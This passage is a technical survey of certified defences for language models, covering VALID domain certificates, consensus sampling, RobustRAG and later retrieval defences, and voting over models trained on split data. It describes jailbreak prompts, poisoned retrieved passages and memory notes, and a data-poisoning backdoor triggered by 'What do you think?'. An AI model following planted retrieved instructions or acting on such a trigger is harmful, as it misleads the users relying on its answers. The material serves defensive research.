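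Nobody can list all of U, so Emde and colleagues take the largest ε_y over a finite collection of off-topic texts. The resulting domain certificate is a proof for the texts in the collection and an estimate for the rest of U.

### Accepting or rejecting a reply

The VALID algorithm uses two models. A large general model L writes the replies. A small guide model G, trained from scratch only on in-domain text, assigns each finished reply y a probability G(y) without seeing the prompt.

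1. Sample a reply y from L and count its tokens, N.
2. Compute L(y | x) and G(y).
3. Return y if log₂(L(y | x) / G(y)) ≤ kN, where k is a threshold the developer sets.
4. Otherwise try again, up to T attempts in all, and then abstain.

The threshold grows with N because the ratio is a product over tokens. The guide assigns a lower probability to even a good reply as it gets longer.

The bound follows from step 3. A reply that passes satisfies L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y). In any one attempt, L proposes y with probability L(y | x), so the chance of returning y in that attempt is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). If y fails the test, the chance is zero. Adding up the attempts gives

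M(y | x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side. An attacker can use it to raise L's probability for y, but VALID discards the reply if that probability exceeds a ceiling that depends only on y.

Emde and colleagues illustrate the rule with a large model that gives each token a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 in an on-topic reply and 0.01 in an off-topic one. The log ratios are then 1 and 3.3 bits per token, so k = 2 accepts the first reply and rejects the second. If the off-topic reply has 20 tokens and T = 1, its bound is

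2⁴⁰ × 0.01²⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻²⁸.

This makes attacks harder. A prompt such as "Repeat after me", followed by the unwanted text, raises the probability L gives that text close to 1, which ensures that the text is rejected. To avoid rejection, the attacker needs a prompt under which L gives the text an average probability of at most 0.04 per token, but L then almost never generates it.

The bound shrinks with length only if 2^k times the guide's average probability per token is below 1. Short texts therefore get weak bounds. In the example, an off-topic reply of two tokens has a bound of 0.0016.

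### Tests on plays, news and medicine

Emde and colleagues tested the method on three subjects. For Shakespeare's plays and for computer science news, L was a two-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the subject, and the off-topic texts included film reviews and an old Bible text. For medicine, L was Llama-3-8B, and the off-topic texts were answers to general-knowledge questions. The guide for medicine had 184 million parameters and was trained on about 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions.

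They set k so that VALID rejected 10% of legitimate texts. In all three subjects, 95% of the off-topic texts then had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. For medicine, they also compared each bound with the probability that L gave the same text after an ordinary prompt. The bound was lower by a median factor of 10²⁴, and by a factor of at least 10⁶ for 99% of the texts. This comparison may understate the protection, since an attacker's prompt could raise L's probability well above its ordinary level. For a tenth of the off-topic replies that L wrote itself, however, the bound was at least 10⁸ times higher than L's ordinary probability.

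Some choices of test data favour the method. In the medical tests, Emde and colleagues focused on replies of at least ten tokens and removed answers that could also be medical, such as "10 million people every year". In the news tests, the texts with the highest probabilities were junk, such as one repeated place name, so they reported the 99.99th percentile instead of the maximum. The percentile is sensible for judging risk, but the definition requires the maximum.

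A domain certificate requires rejecting more legitimate replies than most atomic ones because the worst text in the collection sets the threshold. For medicine, ε = 10⁻⁵ with one attempt meant rejecting 15% of legitimate replies. Allowing five attempts roughly halved the rejections at most thresholds and raised the bound only fivefold. Repeated attempts help only if L samples its tokens at random, since otherwise it generates the same reply each time.

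The service that Emde and colleagues use as an example answers about 315 million requests a year. With a bound of 10⁻⁵, the same unwanted text could appear about 3,000 times a year if every request were an attack that reached the bound. A bound of 10⁻¹⁰ would reduce this to about once in 30 years, but with far fewer useful answers. On PubMedQA, L scored 73.4% without a certificate, 66.7% at 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰. A question counted as correct if L chose the right option and VALID accepted the written answer supplied with the dataset, so the test did not measure the quality of L's own wording.

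Scores were much lower on the medical questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The score was 37.1% at ε = 1, which guarantees nothing, and 14.1% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. Emde and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the two datasets, which leads the guide to assign many MMLU answers a probability almost as low as that of off-topic text. The guide seems to have learned PubMedQA's style as well as its subject.

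### From one text to all unwanted texts

Summing the atomic bounds gives a limit on the probability of any unwanted text at all. For the unwanted texts of one length N, the sum is

T × 2^(kN) × G(U_N),

where G(U_N) is the total probability that the guide gives to all of them. At k = 2 and N = 20, the multiplier is about 10¹², so the guide must give the whole set less than 10⁻¹² before the sum guarantees anything.

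Suppose each of the 20 positions can hold any of 30 words, and the guide gives each word a probability of 0.01. This allows 30²⁰, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹, texts. Each has the bound 1.1 × 10⁻²⁸ from the earlier example, so the bounds add up to about 38.

The system can actually fail in this way. If a prompt makes L choose among the 30 words at random, each text has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. The log ratio is 1.7 bits per token, so VALID accepts every one of these texts. The system then produces unwanted text every time without violating any atomic certificate. Real sentences allow fewer words at each position, and with ten per position the sum would be only 10⁻⁸. But any of the many possible wordings would serve someone who wants instructions for tax fraud.

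VALID adapts an idea from copyright protection that bounds the probability of whole sets of texts. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) compares a model with a "safe" one that was not trained on a particular protected work. If no text is more than 2^K times as likely under the first model as under the safe one, then no set of texts is either. With K = 20 bits, a set with probability 10⁻¹² under the safe model has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁶ under the first.

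VALID could also use a fixed K, but on-topic replies in the example use up one bit of it per token. With K = 20, VALID would reject on-topic replies longer than 20 tokens and still accept off-topic replies of up to six tokens. Scaling the threshold with length avoids this, but the multiplier in the bound then grows exponentially with length.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, keep the multiplier fixed by using several large models, of which at least s are safe. The algorithm picks a model at random, samples a reply and computes its probability under every model. It accepts the reply with probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of them all, and abstains after R failed rounds. In each round, the chance of returning a given text is at most its average probability under the safe models. Summing over any unwanted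 set and over R rounds gives

P(reply in U | x) ≤ R × (average probability of U under the s safe models).

If two of three models each produce unwanted text with probability 10⁻⁶ and R = 10, the bound is 10⁻⁵, whatever the third model does. The bound holds for every prompt, but its value depends on the prompt. A jailbreak that works on all the models makes the bound large. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to be more useful against hidden backdoors in one model than against jailbreaks.

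Longer replies can also make the method abstain more often, because two safe models may word similar replies differently, and the overlap between their distributions can shrink exponentially with length. In a small test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources produced pictures containing a hidden credit card number. The method never returned such a picture, and abstentions fell from 37% at R = 1 to none at R = 4. Kalai and colleagues have not tested it on long texts. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a successor that never abstains.

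Nazeri and colleagues use sampling to bound the total probability of all unwanted replies, but only for one prompt at a time. *C-SafeGen* (2026) computes a high-confidence upper bound on the risk scored by a guardrail model for a given method of generating text. If ten thousand sampled replies in a row are harmless, the total probability of an unwanted reply is below about 0.05%, with 99% confidence. This bound is far larger than 10⁻²⁸, but it covers all the unwanted wordings together.

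None of these bounds covers a text assembled over many requests. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) raises this objection to the copyright guarantee, and it applies to VALID too. Suppose an attacker splits the 20-token text from the example into ten replies of two tokens, and the guide still gives each token a probability of 0.01. The bound for each piece is 0.0016, so an attacker who reaches it needs about 6,000 requests to collect all ten.

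### Pretrained guides

Zhang, Qian and colleagues retested VALID with its published guide in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (March 2026) and found much weaker results. As off-topic texts, they used real non-medical chatbot conversations. In this test, VALID rejected more than half of legitimate medical replies at every bound below 1.

Their alternative, PRISM, starts from a pretrained model with one billion parameters and trains it on medical and off-topic replies. One version, PRISM-GA, raises the guide's probability for medical text and lowers it for off-topic text. Another, PRISM-BC, turns the guide into a classifier that scores a whole reply as medical or not. The table gives certified scores on PubMedQA.

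| Method | Tested by | No certificate | ε = 10⁻⁵ | ε = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALID | Emde and colleagues | 73.4% | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID | Zhang and colleagues | 72.5% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-GA | Zhang and colleagues | 72.5% | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-BC | Zhang and colleagues | 72.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The two rows for VALID probably differ because of the off-topic texts. A single off-topic text with a high guide probability forces a stricter threshold on every reply, so a domain certificate means little without the collection of off-topic texts it is based on.

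PRISM-BC appears to give a tight certificate with almost no drawbacks, but this deserves some suspicion because the derivation of the bound never uses the fact that G is a probability. Any positive score works, as long as it depends only on the reply. In the extreme case, a list of banned texts gives each one a score of zero and therefore an atomic certificate with ε = 0, yet every paraphrase still gets through. A very small ε therefore shows only that the texts in the collection score very low. Testing is the only way to find out whether other unwanted texts do too. In tests, PRISM-BC separated medical replies almost perfectly from two sets of conversations that were not used in its training. But classifier scores, unlike probabilities, need not add up to 1 over all texts, so they give no useful bound for the whole set of unwanted texts.

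### Deciding what is off-topic

The developer decides what the certificate means by choosing the guide's training data and then choosing which texts U contains. Emde and colleagues suggest asking whether an attacker would want a text and whether it could harm the users, the company or anyone else. For a medical assistant, "The sky is blue" repeated three times fails both tests and can stay out of U. Advice on tax fraud belongs in U. A love poem is harmless, but a company might include it to stop people from using its computers for free.

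An attacker can also slightly alter a text in U. Emde and colleagues consider a prompt that makes L begin its reply with a string of symbols chosen to raise the probability the guide gives the reply. The new reply has its own valid bound, but that bound may be higher than the original's, and the new reply is unlikely to be in the test collection. The researchers argue that the guide would still give low probability to bomb-making instructions because its training data contained none.

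Harmful text within the subject is a harder problem. A single "not" can turn a true medical statement into a false one, and a small guide may assign the two similar probabilities. Emde and colleagues accept that VALID probably cannot make a model truthful or well behaved within its subject. Zhang and colleagues tested this by reversing the correct answers in PubMedQA and having a language model write convincing explanations for the false ones. VALID correctly ranked an acceptable reply above a false one about 80% of the time. A pretrained model with no special training did so 84% of the time, and PRISM-BC 92%.

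### Use with a general assistant

A general assistant has no narrow subject for the guide to learn. A guide trained on everything people legitimately ask about would give much higher probabilities to text that resembles harmful instructions, which would weaken the bounds.

Hiding the prompt from the guide can also make VALID reject acceptable text that repeats details from the prompt. Suppose a user asks for a letter that quotes a ten-digit order number. L copies the number from the prompt with near certainty, but the guide, which has not seen the prompt, gives it a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. The number alone adds 33 bits to the log ratio, which uses up the full allowance for 16 tokens at k = 2. Translations and summaries of a user's own documents consist largely of such details, so VALID would reject many of them.

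Letting the trusted model see the prompt solves this problem but weakens the guarantee. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a prompt that contains a protected text and asks the model to print it. The trusted model will print it too, so the bound relative to that model still holds but doesn't prevent the text from being printed. They consider this acceptable for copyright because the user already had the text. The same reasoning may apply to harmful instructions, but a jailbreak that works on both models would be a real failure.

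*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to general-purpose models. The safe model, trained only on openly licensed text, receives the prompt and everything written so far. At each token, the program mixes the two models' probabilities and limits how far the mixture can diverge from the safe model, using a fixed budget. Unused budget carries over to later tokens. With a 70-billion-parameter model and a 1.8-billion-parameter safe model, generation took 1.1 times as long as usual. Across six pairs of models, the method removed up to 75% of the excess copying from novels while keeping the text nearly as fluent and factual as before.

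The main version limits the average log ratio over the texts the system writes, which is much weaker than limiting the ratio for every text. If the budget is 20 bits and the safe model gives an unwanted set of texts a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a limit on every text keeps the set's probability below 2⁻⁸⁰, while a limit on the average guarantees only that it is below about 21%. The proof by He and colleagues also works for the stricter limit. They suggest using the method wherever a capable model has to stay close to a trusted one, but their main experiments measure copying, not resistance to jailbreaks.

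## Certifying token sequences when training data or retrieved documents are corrupted

When the exact words matter, as in a dose, an opening time or a bank transfer, the tokens themselves need a certificate, not just a low probability of unwanted text. Tokens can be certified against attackers who leave the prompt unchanged but corrupt the documents a model reads or the examples it learns from. The defender splits this data into separate parts, gets an answer from each part and combines the answers by voting, so each corrupted item can affect only one vote.

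### Answering from each document separately

Many chatbots and search engines use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program looks up passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. An attacker who gets one malicious page into the search results can often control the answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced RobustRAG, the first defence with certificates against this attack. In their threat model, the attacker knows everything about the defence and can add k passages to the search results, with any content and at any rank. If the program reads ten passages, these push out the k lowest-ranked clean ones, leaving 10 − k clean passages.

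For multiple-choice questions, the model answers once from each passage and the most common answer wins. If k passages are corrupted, the answer is safe when it leads by more than k votes among the remaining clean passages, because each corrupted passage can add only one vote for a rival. In the earlier voting argument, a corrupted model cut the lead by two because its vote moved from the leading answer to a rival.

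Free text needs another way to combine answers, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" would count as different votes. One version of RobustRAG votes on keywords instead.

1. Ask the model to answer from each passage alone, or to reply "I don't know".
2. Extract the keywords from each answer and count how many answers contain each one.
3. Keep the keywords that reach a threshold, which for short answers is a fifth of the informative answers or three, whichever is lower.
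4. Ask the model to answer the question from these keywords, without the passages.

If k passages are corrupted, they can raise any keyword's count by at most k. Suppose nine clean passages each give an answer about the highest mountain, with "Everest" in eight answers and "Himalayas" in one. One corrupted passage brings the number of answers to ten and the threshold for keeping a keyword to two. The attacker can decide whether "Himalayas" is kept, but a keyword that appears only in the corrupted passage's answer, such as "Fuji", gets one vote and is dropped. To certify the question, the program generates a final answer for every set of keywords the attacker could produce and takes the worst one.

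This argument fails if the threshold is k or lower, because the attacker can then introduce any keyword. With one corrupted passage, the threshold is that low when four or fewer clean passages give an answer. Xiang and colleagues' published certification procedure does not check for this case, so some of the keyword certificates may be invalid.

The other version combines probabilities while the model writes. At each step, the model computes next-token probabilities from each passage separately, and the program adds them up. Let A and B be the totals of the two leading tokens. If A − B exceeds a threshold η, the program writes the leading token. Otherwise it writes the token the model would choose without any passages, which the attacker cannot influence. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so k corrupted passages can change the gap by at most k. The gap among the clean passages then determines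 what can happen:

| Gap A − B among clean passages | Next token under any attack |
|---|---|
| Above η + k | The leading token |
| Above both η − k and k − η, up to η + k | The leading token or the no-passage token |
| Above 0, up to η − k | The no-passage token |
| Anything else | Possibly a token the attacker chose |

For short answers η is zero, so every token needs a gap above k. If the totals are 6.2 for "nine" and 2.1 for "ten", one corrupted passage cannot change the token. In the second row of the table, the certifier must follow both possible tokens because each leads to different text. The number of possible replies can double at every such step.

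### Certified answers and the value of the documents

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions from each question set and 50 biographies, using ten passages, one of them corrupted. The table gives results for the language model Mistral-7B, with simple voting for multiple choice and keywords for the rest. Another language model scored the biographies out of 100.

| Task | Model without documents | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
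|---|---|---|---|
| Current events, multiple choice | 9% | 81% | 71% |
| Current events, short answer | 8% | 71% | 38% |
| General questions, short answer | 30% | 61% | 26% |
| Biographies | 59 | 65 | 47 |

Corrupted documents cannot affect a model that answers without retrieval, so its ordinary score is also a certified score. RobustRAG's certified scores were higher than this baseline on current events, where the model answered poorly without documents, but lower on general questions and biographies. With Llama 2, which was less accurate without documents, the certified scores were higher than the baseline on every task.

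Adding up probabilities gave similar results for short answers and a certified score of 51 for biographies at η = 4. Setting η = 1 produced better biographies, but for some certificates there were so many possible replies that the researchers scored only a random sample of 100. Those scores are estimates, because the sample may not include the worst reply.

In tests, two known attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time against RobustRAG, while undefended models gave the attacker's answer up to 97% of the time on short questions. Answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as usual, well below a tenfold slowdown, because each call reads only one passage. Certified accuracy falls as the attacker adds passages and reaches zero when five of the ten passages are the attacker's.

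The certificate can be computed only for test questions, because it requires clean passages and the correct answer, and a search engine has neither when a user asks something new. The method also works best for questions that one passage can answer. If the answer requires combining facts from two passages, no single voter receives both.

### Later defences for retrieved text

Later methods usually produce better answers than RobustRAG but rely on stronger assumptions. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also gets an answer from each document separately, then uses a second model to detect which answers contradict each other. It finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't conflict, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked documents, and gives that set to the language model. When the top-ranked document contained malicious instructions, biographies generated with Mistral-7B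 scored 70 under ReliabilityRAG and 57 under RobustRAG.

The proof covers attackers who corrupt up to a fifth of the documents, if the contradiction detector is accurate enough. With eight clean documents, the detector must wrongly report a contradiction between two clean answers in fewer than 1 in 16 cases, and this limit tightens as the number of documents grows. The detector used is 91% accurate on ordinary test pairs and 70% accurate on deliberately difficult ones. Those tests measure a slightly different task, but the results give little reason to think the detector would meet the condition against an attacker who writes text to mislead it.

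Other proofs give weaker guarantees, which don't cover the answer itself. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies center smoothing to subsets of the retrieved documents. This bounds how far a numerical summary of the chosen documents can move, but not how much the generated text can change. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that its filter removes every poisoned document if most documents are clean and another model's internal representations clearly separate clean documents from poisoned ones. The paper doesn't claim that every false document is separated this way.

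When an AI agent saves notes from its conversations, an attacker can keep adding poisoned ones. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, points out that RobustRAG's certificate fails once every group of passages contains a poisoned one. The proposed method retrieves 20 notes, gives the model five of them at random, repeats this random draw for a total of five runs, and returns a reply that matches the majority verdict of a judge. If one note is poisoned, each run includes it with probability 25%, and at least three of the five runs include it with probability 10.4%, which bounds the attack's success rate. In 450 trials the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. With two poisoned notes, the bound rises to 40%.

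### Voting on each token with separately trained models

Ghitu and Wicker use the same principle against poisoned training data. They train models as in Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation, but have them vote on each token. All the models then continue from the text with the winning token added. Computing the certificate requires neither clean data nor a correct answer, so a user can do it for any prompt.

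The vote must be reproducible, or it could change without an attack. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed before training. Ghitu and Wicker let the models choose tokens with some randomness, so their proof holds only if the seeds for those choices are fixed too.

A token is stable against k changes if it leads by at least 2k + 1 votes. The table shows how 20 models might vote after "The museum opens at", and how an attacker could make "five" win.

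| Token | Original votes | After 1 change | After 3 changes | After 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nine | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| ten | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| eight | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| five | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

"Nine" leads "ten" by one vote, so the token has no stability certificate because one corrupted model could make "ten" win. But if the user only needs to rule out "five", the attacker must corrupt five models to produce it.

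Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), Ghitu and Wicker's main contribution, computes this second number. The cheapest attack takes each vote from the strongest rival and gives it to the target. When the strongest rival falls level with the next one, the attacker lowers both together, and so on. If the target starts with v votes and each rival c has V_c, the target can win after r changes only if

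Σ max(0, V_c − (v + r − 1)) ≤ r,

where the sum runs over the rivals. The left side is the number of votes the rivals must lose to fall below the target's new total of v + r. For "five", four changes would have to remove seven votes, which is impossible, while five changes have to remove five. The closed formula in the paper does not subtract the votes the target already had, so it can overstate the budget for a target with some support.

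When votes are divided, an attacker can force any target token by corrupting fewer models. If 20 models split evenly among five tokens, an attacker can produce a token that no model chose by corrupting five models, compared with 11 if the vote is unanimous.

### From tokens to sentences and phrases

Each token's certificate assumes that the earlier tokens stay the same, so the first L tokens are stable up to the smallest budget among them. Ghitu and Wicker also use a minimum to certify against a harmful sentence. For each word in the sentence, they insert the preceding words into the text and compute how many changes would make the model choose that word next. With fewer changes than the smallest of these numbers, the attacker cannot force any word of the sentence, even if the words before it are already there.

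Taking the minimum over the words of a sentence rules out every word individually, which is more than a user needs to rule out the sentence as a whole. The attacker has to win every vote with the same corrupted training set, so the sentence requires at least as many changes as its hardest word. If the words require three, six and two changes, the minimum is two, but no attacker can produce all three words with fewer than six.

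Token-by-token voting is slow because every model has to wait for the vote on each token before continuing. In phrase voting, each model writes several tokens on its own, and the vote is over whole phrases. The proof is the same, with phrases as the labels. Later phrases still depend on earlier ones, so the budget for a prefix is again the smallest budget among its phrases.

Phrase voting can give a larger or smaller budget than token voting. Suppose 12 of 20 models write "The museum opens at nine", and the other eight begin with "It" but finish in eight different ways. The vote on the first token is 12 to 8, which withstands one change, while the phrase vote is 12 to 1 and withstands five. However, longer phrases give models more chances to differ. If each of five tokens gets 18 of the 20 votes, but a different pair of models dissents on each token, token voting withstands seven changes.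 Only ten models write the exact phrase, so phrase voting withstands at most four.

In tests, voting on five-token phrases gave validity certificates about as strong as voting on single tokens did, with roughly a fifth of the computation. Phrase voting did not reduce computation for stability certificates, because the program generated each model's reply only once in either case.

### Tool calls with 500 models

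In the largest experiment, an assistant chose among 150 software tools. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model, so each copy was trained on 100 examples. They compared two kinds of training with the original model.

| Training | Correct tool | Median certified budget | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | none | 0.3 s |
| Last three layers | 54% | 163 | about 25 s |
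| All layers | 67% | 249 | 150 s |

With 500 models, the method can certify robustness to at most 249 inserted or deleted training examples, about 0.5% of the training set, since 250 corrupted models could produce a tie. Editing an example counts as one deletion and one insertion, so this budget covers only 124 arbitrary edits.

Ghitu and Wicker present this as a test of validity in which every other valid tool call is treated as harmful. But an attacker who can choose any other tool will choose the runner-up, so the test is close to a test of stability. The median also includes the third of calls that go to the wrong tool, and the models may agree on many of those.

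Running 500 models one after another at 0.3 seconds each takes 150 seconds. With enough hardware, running them all at once reduces the delay to 0.3 seconds, but the amount of computation stays the same. Training only the last three layers reduces the computation because the models share the first 13 layers, which then need to run only once.

### Preference training with 20 models

The second experiment covers ordinary replies. To make a model more helpful and less harmful, developers often train it on pairs of replies in which people preferred one to the other. Ghitu and Wicker split such a dataset into 20 parts and trained models with one to four billion parameters. The table compares plain voting with a run-off, a second round in which the models choose between the two leading tokens. Certified length is the average number of tokens, counted from the start of a reply, that cannot change.

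| Model | Voting | First token stable, 1 change | First token stable, 9 changes | Certified length, 1 change | Certified length, 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Plain | 95% | 46% | 6.14 | 0.50 |
| OLMo-1B | Run-off | 100% | 62% | 8.09 | 0.80 |
| Gemma2-2B | Plain | 86% | 10% | 5.75 | 0.25 |
| Gemma2-2B | Run-off | 100% | 42% | 8.31 | 0.78 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Plain | 92% | 23% | 6.30 | 0.45 |
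| Qwen1.5-4B | Run-off | 100% | 54% | 7.96 | 1.30 |

Six tokens are about half a sentence. With 20 models, plain voting withstands nine changes only if the vote is unanimous. The 46% for OLMo-1B is therefore the share of prompts on which all 20 models chose the same first token. Nine is the limit for plain voting with 20 models, however large the training set is. Raising that limit requires more models, each trained on less data.

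To test validity, the researchers needed a harmful text for each prompt. The dataset pairs a harmless reply with a more helpful but possibly unsafe one, and they used the second as the target. They assumed that the model had already written the beginning of the target and computed whether an attacker could force it to continue. TPA certified an average of 20 to 25 tokens when one example was changed, many more than in the stable prefixes, and eight or nine tokens when nine examples were changed.

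These certified lengths depend on the target string. The certificate for each prompt covers one fixed string, which may not be harmful, and an attacker could write the same instructions in other words. A long certified length is easier to get for an unusual wording that few of the models would generate anyway.

### One attack against many prompts

A poisoned training set affects every prediction at once, whereas an attacker who changes inputs has to attack each one separately. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) therefore certify many predictions together. They compute the largest number of predictions that a single poisoned training set could change and subtract it from the total.

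Suppose models A, B and C vote on three questions. A and B form the majority on the first, B and C on the second, and A and C on the third. Each answer could change if one model in its majority were corrupted, so none can be certified on its own. But each model belongs to only two of the majorities, so if only one model is corrupted, at least one answer stays the same.

Finding the worst attack is NP-hard, so Chen and colleagues split the test questions into small groups, find the worst attack on each and add up the losses. This still gives a valid lower bound, and larger groups make it tighter. Their certificate also covers bagging, in which models train on random, overlapping samples of the data. One poisoned example can then affect many models, so they assign each example by a fixed function of its content, which limits how many models it can affect.

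Ghitu and Wicker adapted this certificate to text and applied it to batches of 100 prompts. For stability the gains were modest. OLMo-1B's certified length rose from 6.14 to 7.28 tokens at one change and hardly moved at nine. For validity they were very large, as these results for nine changed examples show:

| Model | First token safe, separate | First token safe, collective | Certified length, separate | Certified length, collective |
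|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 55% | 99% | 9.2 | 22.9 |
| Gemma2-2B | 26% | 96% | 8.2 | 21.5 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 39% | 93% | 8.6 | 21.2 |

The larger numbers apply to an attacker who must succeed on many prompts with the same nine changes. An attacker who targets one prompt can use all nine changes on it, so the separate certificate applies. Ghitu and Wicker motivate the method with a conversation in which the user asks "Are you sure?" and the attack fails unless the second reply is also harmful. That may be true for a careful user, but someone who acts on the first reply is harmed regardless of the second.

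The validity gains also look too large. If none of 20 models votes for the target, nine corrupted models can overturn agreement among at most 17. Corrupting nine at random would then make the target win 14% of the time, or 60% of the time if only 15 agree. For Gemma2-2B, 74% of prompts can be broken when the nine models are chosen separately for each prompt. The best single set of nine must do at least as well as a random set, so it should break at least a tenth of all prompts, assuming that both tests used similar prompts and the same rule for ties. Under the reported certificate, fewer than 5% can be broken.

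An error in the optimisation program might explain the difference. In the printed version, the attacker can corrupt only models that already vote for the target, whereas the proof excludes exactly those models. The program also maximises the number of changed prompts, but the theorem uses the result as the number of safe ones. If the experiments used the printed version, the collective validity figures are not certificates.

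### Poisoning beyond the certified budget

Ghitu and Wicker also tested a practical attack that poisoned about 10% of the preference data to make the models mention a particular subject, such as Tesla, whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?" On such prompts, a single OLMo-1B model mentioned Tesla 49 percentage points more often than a clean model did, while the 20 voting models mentioned it 6 points more often. No certificate covers this result, because so many poisoned examples would reach every model. Part of the improvement may come from shorter training. Each voter trained for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000, so the voters had less opportunity to learn the attack.

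In this experiment the certificate covers only the preference data. All 20 voters start from the same pretrained model, so poisoned data in its original training set would affect every voter, and the vote would not help. Ghitu and Wicker state that attacks through the prompt, other attacks at the time of use and triggered backdoors remain open problems. If an attacker rewrites the prompt, the models vote again, and the winner may be different.

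Counting corrupted examples also works poorly when one supplier is dishonest. If that supplier provides 2,500 of 50,000 examples, splitting the data by content among 500 models exposes nearly all of them to its examples. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) instead train one model per supplier, so a dishonest supplier controls only one model. They combine the models' token probabilities, for example by taking the lowest probability any model gives each token, and use the result to write new replies, on which they train a new model. This model needs only one run per token and behaved much like the full group in tests, but it has no certificate.
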